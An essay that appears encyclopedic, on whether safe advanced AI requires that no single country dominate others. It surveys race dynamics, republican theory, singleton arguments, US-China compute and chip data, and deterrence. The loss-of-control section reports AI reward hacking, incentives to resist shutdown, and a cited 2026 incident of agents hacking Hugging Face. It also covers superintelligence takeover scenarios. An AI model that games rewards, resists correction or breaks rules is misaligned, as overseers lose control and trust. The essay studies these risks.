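# Preventing any single country from dominating others as a condition for safe advanced AI

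## Why one state's domination is said to make advanced AI unsafe

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Much of the effort to make it safe goes into building systems that do what their makers intend. Some scholars and officials think this engineering will not be enough. They believe advanced AI can be safe only if no single country can use it to control the others, and that only strong international institutions can prevent such control. The idea draws on the study of how states behave with no government above them, and on the republican tradition in philosophy, which treats subjection to another's power as the opposite of freedom. It has serious opponents, some of whom think a dangerous technology calls for a single dominant power.

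Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if there is an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, notes that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that developers can run many copies of the model at once when training ends. By his estimate, if the model were as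 good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory, this would amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train AI with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about why a system behaves well, so it may act differently once in use. A sufficiently capable system also has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from achieving its aim, whatever the aim is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform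 for sharing AI models, as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to gain rewards. In a large survey of AI researchers that Bengio quotes, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Domination is the power to interfere in another's choices at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. A dominant state is one strong enough to impose its will on all others. Scholars of international relations call it a hegemon. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder, whether a state or a superintelligence, take control of the world against all opposition. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish a state that wages war for global domination with the help of superintelligence from a superintelligence that wages war on its own behalf.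 According to the argument against domination, states that seek global domination make the second kind of war more likely.

### The argument, step by step

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Joined up, it runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could let one state control all the others.
2. That prospect makes states race for it, cut safety work and fear attack.
3. If one state wins, nobody outside it can correct its errors or abuses.
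4. Equal strength does not remove the danger, because equals with no authority above them also race.
5. So safety needs institutions strong enough to bind the most powerful states.

Bengio argues that whoever holds the first superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from getting one. Military analysts ask more narrowly whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods even if they used superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any lead. The rest of the argument does not depend on who is right, because leaders who merely suspect that a rival could gain complete dominance have reason to act on the suspicion. Rendall and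 colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Acting on such suspicions produces a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this can lead to loss of control. A race leaves less time to work out how to keep AI aligned with human aims and draws money and researchers away from the problem. Rivals find it harder to cooperate on safety research. Growing secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder, and programmes come under pressure to loosen restraints. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and expect similar reasoning about AI, in which officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing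 control.

A race could also lead to war before anyone wins it. States have fought preventive wars in the past because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. AI makes relative strength unusually hard to judge because it can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments might each enter a confrontation believing they would win. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the United States or China would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think the temptation to attack would be greatest if a rival's AI were plainly in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that,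 if these assumptions hold, a race heightens the risk of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

The race may not be inevitable. Sarah Kreps, in her contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that as the perceived harm from losing control rises, a mutual moratorium on superintelligence becomes more likely to serve each state's own interest. It is also unclear how many parties are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that actors associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a China bent on superintelligence and lasting dominance. However, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese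 company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. The safest reading is that the prospect of domination produces a race when leaders fear a rival's victory more than the technology, which depends on beliefs that can change.

If one state came to dominate the others, the world would lose the outside pressures that now correct a state's mistakes. *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the clearest account of these pressures, although Bostrom does not oppose concentrated power as such. When a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system today, competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and more flourishing societies give its reformers a model. None of these mechanisms operates where one bad authority controls everything. The same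 reasoning applies to mistakes with AI, because if the dominant state deployed a system with a hidden flaw, no foreign government would be strong enough to make it stop.

The argument tends to overlook the courts, press and elections that a victorious democracy would still have. Bengio gives a reason to doubt that these checks would hold. He observes that modern democracy developed under conditions where no single person could easily defeat a majority able to communicate and coordinate, and the first superintelligence could end those conditions. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. These are reasons not to rely on domestic checks, but they do not show that such checks must fail.

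Governments have often relied on a balance of power, in which no state can overcome the others combined. But a balance still leaves states in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, where no higher authority can enforce rules on them. Two equal powers cannot see into each other's laboratories, and each knows that the other might pull ahead. Small differences did not upset the nuclear balance of the Cold War, because a few extra warheads did not let either side escape retaliation. A small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion, however, might grow by itself. Having several equal builders also increases the chance of error. Rendall and his co-authors invoke the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several parties can take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious of them decides the outcome for all.

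Bengio calls for an authority that binds all the strong states at once. He identifies four dangers: adversaries who use AI to attack, harm to democratic processes, the breakdown of the rule of law as one party gathers power, and rogue AI. He insists that governments address them together, because a race to reach AGI before one's adversaries could greatly increase the last three. Domestically, he wants governments to invest heavily in AI that comes with safety guarantees and to oversee private laboratories much more closely. Internationally, he wants treaties and new checks and balances, so that no person, company or government can use superintelligence unethically for its own benefit, and a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under multilateral governance. Middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not build the leading AI models, seem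 to have the most to gain from this, since whoever won the race would control them.

Agreements to prevent domination cannot work unless states can verify that others are keeping them. Bengio wrote in 2024 that no reliable way to do this existed for AI. He thought the best hope was compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. This was because the hardware supply chain has major bottlenecks and designers could build means of enforcement into the chips.

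The argument that we need strong institutions because equal strength is not enough works by elimination, so it holds only if nothing else can stop the race. A shared interest in a halt, fear of retaliation, or a dominant state that used its position well might also stop it.

### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The claim that AI is safe *only if* no state dominates is strong, because it implies that every world with a dominant state is unsafe, however careful that state is. A weaker claim is that preventing domination makes disaster less likely. A third claim, which goes further than either, is that preventing domination is enough to make AI safe.

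Preventing any one state from dominating others is not enough to make advanced AI safe. If evenly matched states under a fair treaty on the use of AI each built their own superintelligence and got the alignment slightly wrong, no state would dominate, but everyone would be in danger. Bengio expects that rogue AI could emerge anywhere, through carelessness or because somebody's ideology favours it. His first remedy is technical research, which no political arrangement can replace.

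The best-supported claim is that preventing any one country from dominating the others helps make advanced AI safer. If fear of a rival's total victory drives the race, ruling out such a victory should make the race less intense. The method matters, however. An agreement that slows every state reduces the number of hasty builders. Arming each state with equal AI increases that number without ruling out total victory, and it worsens the unilateralist's curse, in which the chance that someone acts rashly rises with the number of actors able to act alone.

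Testing whether safe AI requires preventing domination by one state first requires a definition of "safe". If safety includes freedom from subjection, AI under a dominant state is unsafe by definition. The claim has content only if safety means something a dominant state might in principle provide, which is avoiding loss of control, catastrophic war, and mass harm to people at home or abroad. It is then easy to describe a counterexample in which one state gets far ahead, feels secure enough to slow down, solves alignment, and treats everybody tolerably. That may be improbable, but a defender of the claim still has to show that this outcome cannot be relied upon, and that an outcome must be reliable to count as safe.

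*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show adversaries that it would not pose an existential threat to them, and so lower the risk that they start a preventive war. If this worked, one state could keep a large lead without frightening others into attacking. But a commitment that other countries can enforce is already a step away from domination, because it limits what the leader can do. If the leader could drop the commitment whenever it chose, its domination would remain intact, and rivals would have the least reason to believe the commitment.

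### Offensive realism and the pull toward dominance

Theories of international relations address whether states could ever settle for less than dominance. *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (Tinnirello, 2019) applies one of the bleakest of these theories, the political scientist John Mearsheimer's offensive realism, to AI. According to Snyder's summary in *Mearsheimer's World*, states in an anarchic system are caught in a limitless struggle for power, and they constantly try to gain more because more power makes them more secure. In this theory, even a state that wants only to survive behaves in much the same way as one driven by greed or ideology.

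Tinnirello first describes people's hopes for superintelligence, including cures for terminal diseases and an end to war, injustice and inequality. He then describes the risk that it will decide humans are no longer useful, and says AI will very likely be used in war. He also discusses proposals for AI that benefits everybody, such as Bostrom's "common good principle", which would permit superintelligence only to benefit all humanity and serve widely shared ethical ideals. Rendall and colleagues draw on Tinnirello's chapter for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage could change international relations from anarchy to hierarchy.

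If offensive realism is right, states will struggle to follow the common good principle. A government might sincerely want AI to serve all humanity and still build it for advantage, because it cannot know what other governments are building. New leaders or better values would not change this, because the pressure comes from the structure of the international system. The theory therefore supports the steps about racing and about equals, but it gives much less support to strong institutions as the remedy. States that always seek more power will join an institution only while membership suits them, and the institution will be weakest when one member opens up a lead. An argument from offensive realism to strong institutions must explain why states would make an exception for AI. The most plausible reason is the risk of losing control of AI, since no gain over a rival compensates a state for its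 own destruction.

### Equal power or a global sovereign

The republican tradition defines freedom as the absence of domination. In Philip Pettit's account, the best-known contemporary statement of this view, one person dominates another if they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of those it affects. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave is unfree even if the master never harms him, because the master could do so without consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls the general principle the robustness requirement, which holds that people need to be protected even if others were to decide to interfere with them, and that it is not enough that no one happens to do so.

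Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, extends this to countries. He imagines a small republic beside a far larger neighbour with more economic, military and diplomatic weight. He argues that even a friendly neighbour dominates the republic, because its friendliness depends on its own will. In a state of nature, Wood writes, any difference in power brings domination, however benevolent the parties. He thinks domination could end only if all nations had equal power, so that none could impose its will on another without penalty, or if all came under a global sovereign that protected the weaker from the stronger. He rejects equal power as normatively unacceptable and infeasible even in theory, and concludes that consistent republicans must work toward a global state. He sets aside whether anyone should be a republican.

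Wood does not think legal equality is enough. He asks for equal sovereign liberties that are actually enforced, a say for every nation in decisions that affect it, and a minimum standard of welfare so that poor nations can refuse exploitative bargains. The concern behind the welfare condition also applies to AI. A country whose hospitals and ministries ran on another country's models could hold every formal right and still be unable to refuse such a bargain.

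Equal power has another weakness, which philosophers call the coalition problem. Keith Dowding pointed out that for any individual, there is always some group of others who could stop that individual from acting. If possible groups count as dominating, then everyone is always dominated and the charge of domination is meaningless. Frank Lovett's solution, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to count only groups that have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to. Military alliances fit that description, so equal strength would not protect one of ten states if the other nine were allies. A global sovereign would avoid dominating its members only if they could contest what it does.

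### Mutual restraint

Wood's choice seems to cover every option partly because the authority he places above states is itself a state. The political scientist Daniel Deudney had already questioned that assumption in *Bounding Power* (2007). His republicanism is a theory of security, and its main claim is that people are secure only when they avoid the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy. He coined the word "negarchy" for what lies between them. In a review of the book, Inoguchi (2008) explains negarchy as an order in which mutual restraints serve most of the functions that subordination serves in a hierarchy.

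In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains how nuclear weapons led him to the idea of world government. They made every part of the world vulnerable to violence from every other part, so one should expect either a catastrophic war or an exit from anarchy. States used to form when one group became militarily dominant and subdued the rest, but this no longer works because nuclear weapons have made it easy to destroy an opponent and very hard to conquer one. Humanity also has no outside enemy to unite against. He thinks the remaining option is for states to place a growing set of authoritative restraints on one another, while reducing their nuclear forces and making them slower to use. One measure he describes would give a global agency part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons. Deudney sees arms control as the beginning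 of such a system, which he counts as world government but considers very different from a world state.

He and Devanshu Singh applied the approach to AI in "Bounding Superpowers", a 2024 essay for the magazine *Isonomia Quarterly* that used republican constitutionalism as its frame. The magazine's editor told the World Government Research Network that the essay was about superintelligence and constitutional republics. Rendall and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the view that the first party to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and they quote its judgement that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

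That judgement is hard to reconcile with the nuclear argument. In 2016 Deudney thought that the great imbalances of violent power needed for conquest were unlikely to return on Earth. Superintelligence might bring them back and again allow one power to create a world state by defeating the others. In that case, mutual restraint would have to be in place before anyone had a decisive advantage, because afterwards the other states would have no means of restraining the winner. Nuclear arms control could begin later, after several states had arsenals, because each could still hurt the others. Applied to AI, Deudney's practices might mean slower development, no concentration of the largest computing clusters under one government, and a rule that several states must consent before anyone trains or deploys the most powerful systems, much as his agency would hold part of the nuclear codes.

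Inoguchi's objection to the book applies more strongly to AI. He says Deudney does not explain how the world could reach the order he proposes without much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, both of which the theory is meant to avoid. He asks who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons, and whether the United States would go first. A country leading in AI would face a similar request earlier, while it still hoped to win.

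### The case for a single decision-maker

Bostrom's 2005 note is the main theoretical challenge to this argument. He uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. He takes the idea seriously because a singleton can solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, and the first he lists is dangerous arms races. A singleton has no rivals to race against, so it has no reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

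The argument against domination blames rivalry between states for the pressure to cut corners. But a single dominant power would end that rivalry, and it wouldn't first have to win the consent of states that distrust one another. This challenges the claim that preventing domination is necessary for safe advanced AI.

But Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers more than a single dominant state. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could oppose. Even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced might qualify. The institutions that opponents of domination want fall somewhere in this range. To stop a race, a treaty body must be strong enough that even the most powerful state can't defy it with impunity, and a body that no state can defy has much of a singleton's power, at least over AI. Both sides agree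 that coordination is needed at the highest level, but they disagree about who should do the coordinating and how that party should come to power.

Bostrom partly supports the opponents of domination on how a singleton should come to power. He says a singleton could prevent one state or elite from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous resources for itself. He grants that the victor might well form a singleton, but says one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He warns that trying to create a singleton by force has its own drawbacks and risks when its opponents have significant power. He also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and that good enough surveillance and other security technology might let it last forever. He still thought it more likely than not that life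 originating on Earth would eventually form one.

The remaining objection depends on which risk is greater. People who think that rivals with superintelligence will almost certainly destroy each other, or lose control of it, can reasonably prefer a single dominant power, even if they are unsure how it would behave. Those who think that unchecked power nearly always goes bad, and that this time the damage could not be undone, will accept the risks of rivalry and try to reduce them. Neither situation has a historical precedent from which to estimate the odds.

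### Whether benevolence is a question of safety

The defender of a dominant state will add that the state could be a decent one. Republicans answer that benevolence is no safeguard, since a slave with a kind master may eat well and live to old age but still has no standing of his own. As it stands, that answer concerns freedom. People everywhere might still live unharmed under a dominant state that handled superintelligence with great care. Wood's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it concerns only what freedom demands. Someone who cares only about survival can therefore accept all of it and still choose the dominant state.

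Part of the reply does bear on safety, however. A bridge is safe if it would hold under a heavy lorry, whether or not one has ever crossed it. If AI safety likewise means that disaster would not follow even if a leader died, misjudged or lied, then it has the same structure as the robustness requirement, and a government's present good intentions cannot provide it. Nor do good intentions prevent honest mistakes. A benevolent government can release a misaligned system while sincerely believing that it is helping people, and at that point it would help to have somebody with the knowledge to notice the mistake and the power to intervene.

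*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) connects domination and safety by considering a superintelligent AI in a governing role. Following Pettit, Rost holds that even a perfectly benevolent AI dominates people who cannot effectively contest its decisions. His six conditions for acceptable authority include non-domination, accountability and corrigibility, which is the ability of the governed to correct the governing system or shut it down. These conditions act as separate checks in existing institutions such as central banks and courts. Rost finds that they begin to fail together when the governor is vastly more capable than the governed, because each depends on the same capacity for oversight. For example, inspectors who can open the files and a forum that can order a halt would make the system's power less arbitrary and would also catch its mistakes.

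That is a reason to have checks, but it does not by itself show that they must be foreign. Domestic courts, legislatures and rival agencies could be as good as an international inspectorate at finding flaws in a system before release, perhaps better. They are less likely to protect people abroad, who have no vote and usually no standing to sue. So the republican reply is stronger as a claim about abuse, where the harm falls on outsiders and the state's own citizens may not mind, than as a claim about accidents, where everybody shares the danger and the dominant state has its own reasons to look hard for flaws.

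Rost's analysis also raises a problem for proposals to put an international body in charge of the checking. People can contest a decision only if they understand it well enough to tell that something is wrong. A state that planned with superintelligence would still have human leaders whom others could question, but perhaps nobody involved could understand the reasons behind its plans. Rost thinks better institutional design might fix some of the failures he identifies, such as a very capable authority's tendency to expand its remit. But he sees no design that would secure non-domination under a permanent gap in ability, and says this problem calls for new theory.

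## The American lead in 2026 and whether AI could turn it into control over others

The case against domination starts from the premise that advanced AI could let one state control all the others. In 2026 the obvious candidate is the United States, which has most of the world's compute and the strongest models. Whether it could gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long its lead lasts and what a government can do with that lead.

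### How large the lead in compute is

By a commonly cited estimate, the United States has about 75 percent of global AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Nicolas Miailhe repeated these figures in September 2026 in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a column for The Korea Times. The American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on 500 systems. The research group Epoch AI dates these shares to May 2025. In *GPU Clusters*, it estimates that the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, though it thought the overall distribution broadly representative. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

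Newer figures are similar for the United States and lower for China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share by ownership lower, at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

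China can use more AI chips than it owns, because Chinese laboratories can rent chips in other countries from foreign companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It estimates that China can use the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and will be able to use 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert other chips to H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak operations per second by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

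Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated how much electricity the chips could draw. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow as well. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap to close this decade.

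The comparison covers only two sites, and a country can spread its chips over many, so it is a better guide to what holds China back than to either country's total computing power. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre drawing the same power as a leading American one would do about 40 percent as much computing. China has plenty of electricity. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. If China solved its chip problem, it could expand quickly.

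The American lead belongs mainly to private companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Washington put $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. A government that wanted to use this lead to control other countries would first have to direct the companies. Segal takes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a sign that nobody has settled who governs AI.

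### A much shorter lead in models

The United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training AI as China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress calculated that this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but estimates the actual lead at about six and a half months. Much of the difference comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials reject American accusations that Chinese companies do this maliciously.

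Other measures also show a small gap, though they capture different things. On Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, the best American model in March 2026 scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. This 39-point gap means that users would prefer the American model roughly 56 times in 100, which is easier to interpret than the 2.7 percent gap that commentators cite. But popularity in conversation is weak evidence of military value. A joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, found it well below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in this area.

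A six-month lead would hardly matter for most technologies, since building a factory takes longer. According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the value of a lead in AI depends on whether progress leads to superintelligence or meets limits, and on how easily followers catch up. Even a narrow lead could be decisive if AI can improve itself rapidly, but if its abilities remain uneven and bounded, the advantage goes to whoever uses it most widely. The measured gap is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

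### Chips, export controls and Taiwan

American leverage over China comes mostly from the difficulty of making advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits and doesn't ship them to China. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data. Washington restricts what China can buy at several of these points.

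The restrictions have had a large effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But smugglers do bring finished chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI also notes that American rules generally allow customers to rent chips abroad if they pass certain checks.

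Washington can also give up this leverage. Since January 2026 it has considered licences to sell China the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) describes how the chip bans became something to bargain over in wider trade talks, in which Beijing used its own leverage against American companies. Beijing is also trying to depend less on foreign chips. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese regulators had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

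For years many people thought that Taiwan's chip factories gave it a "silicon shield", because an invasion would cut off supplies that China also needed. An article in Lawfare suggests that export controls could be weakening this protection. The less China can buy from Taiwan, the less it loses if the factories stop, while the United States would still lose a great deal. In Epoch AI's modelling, however, China is still 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But a government would weigh more than relative exposure if it thought the chips were about to give its rival lasting superiority.

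The supply chain also limits what Washington could do alone. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's combination of a protected home market and enormous production capacity. Taiwanese and Dutch companies and their governments therefore hold part of the leverage over Beijing. If the United States turned that leverage against its allies, they could withhold their part of the supply chain in return.

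### Whether one economy could outgrow the rest

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how it would affect American and Chinese power. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence by using it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this would sometimes fail. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, also considers several potential futures.

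Economic growth is the most peaceful way a lead could become control. Suppose a state produces 30 percent of the world's output and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's begins at 30 to 70 and has to reach 90 to 10, which is a 21-fold increase. Each year multiplies the ratio by 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, so the state gets there in about 13 years. Changing the assumptions gives these results:

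| Starting share | Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 3% | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 12.9 | 46.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 10.6 | 38.0 |

The leader's eventual share depends far more on how much faster it grows than the others, and for how long, than on its starting share. If it kept its 27-point growth advantage for five years and the others then matched its growth, its share would settle at about 58 percent. If they matched it after two years, its share would be about 41 percent, which is large, but the rest of the world could comfortably resist it together.

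Growth of 30 percent a year would be unprecedented for a large economy. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks rates in the tens of percent are plausible once robots can do physical work too. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. At the cautious end, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.5 percent over ten years.

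Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a stronger version of the idea, in which growth itself keeps accelerating. AGI would let an economy turn output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, and so on. In Forethought's simplified model, each country's output follows Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. This makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy. If one country starts out twice as large as another, the smaller one will only have doubled by the time the larger one's output reaches infinity. No real economy could follow the equation that far, but the model shows why a modest lead might grow by itself.

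Trade weakens this conclusion, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. If the leader had 25 percent of world output and the others formed a bloc with 75 percent, the bloc would outgrow the leader. So Forethought thinks a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull away. It considers this plausible for the United States after AGI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

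Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Countries that are behind can copy the leader's discoveries, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. AGI could do a great deal of thinking for its owner, but that thinking is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American companies would therefore compete to sell advice to a German manufacturer, and the new machines would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely form of this effort is a bloc of democracies extending its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

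Copying may no longer be a reliable way to catch up once AI systems do all the research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would then largely stop, because no human would hold the secrets any more. The commenter thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start and its neighbours neither attacked it nor cut off its trade. CNAS apparently expects copying to remain possible, since it advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first.

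*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), contains the most detailed model of when a lead fades and when it compounds. The model compares a leader and a follower on the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider deployment, which teaches developers how to improve the AI and earns money for more hardware. Imitation helps the follower catch up, but if these reinforcing effects are stronger, the gap widens even after the original advantage has gone.

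Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth, the two sides returned to parity. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. From an equal start, that requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year, close to the 27 points in the example above. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the two sides converged.

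These proportions are not probabilities. AI that accelerates its own improvement was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, but Sytsma drew the number governing self-improvement evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of all runs had such AI from the outset. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control, and Sytsma stresses that such an economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can compel anyone by force.

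His results on timing are more informative. They show that a slower rise to dominance leaves other countries a real chance to respond. He tested what happened if the follower (or others acting for it) tried to hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich. Even the strongest measures prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12 percent of cases where AI was improving itself, compared with 93 percent where the gap came from ordinary reinvestment and learning.

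### Military power and the nuclear exception

James Fearon, in his chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, explains why a leader with 90 percent of world output still might not be able to give orders to North Korea. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between major powers. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

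To change this, AI would have to either make it possible to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike or provide a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons all at once. It would take thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success, however clever the plan. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could even keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal.

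Missile defence faces a similar problem, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A state that feared its rival could intercept all its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory or place them near the rival's ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence have already contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

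Others are less confident. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade, including impenetrable missile defences. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers exotic methods such as tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, and still expects that dozens of warheads might survive.

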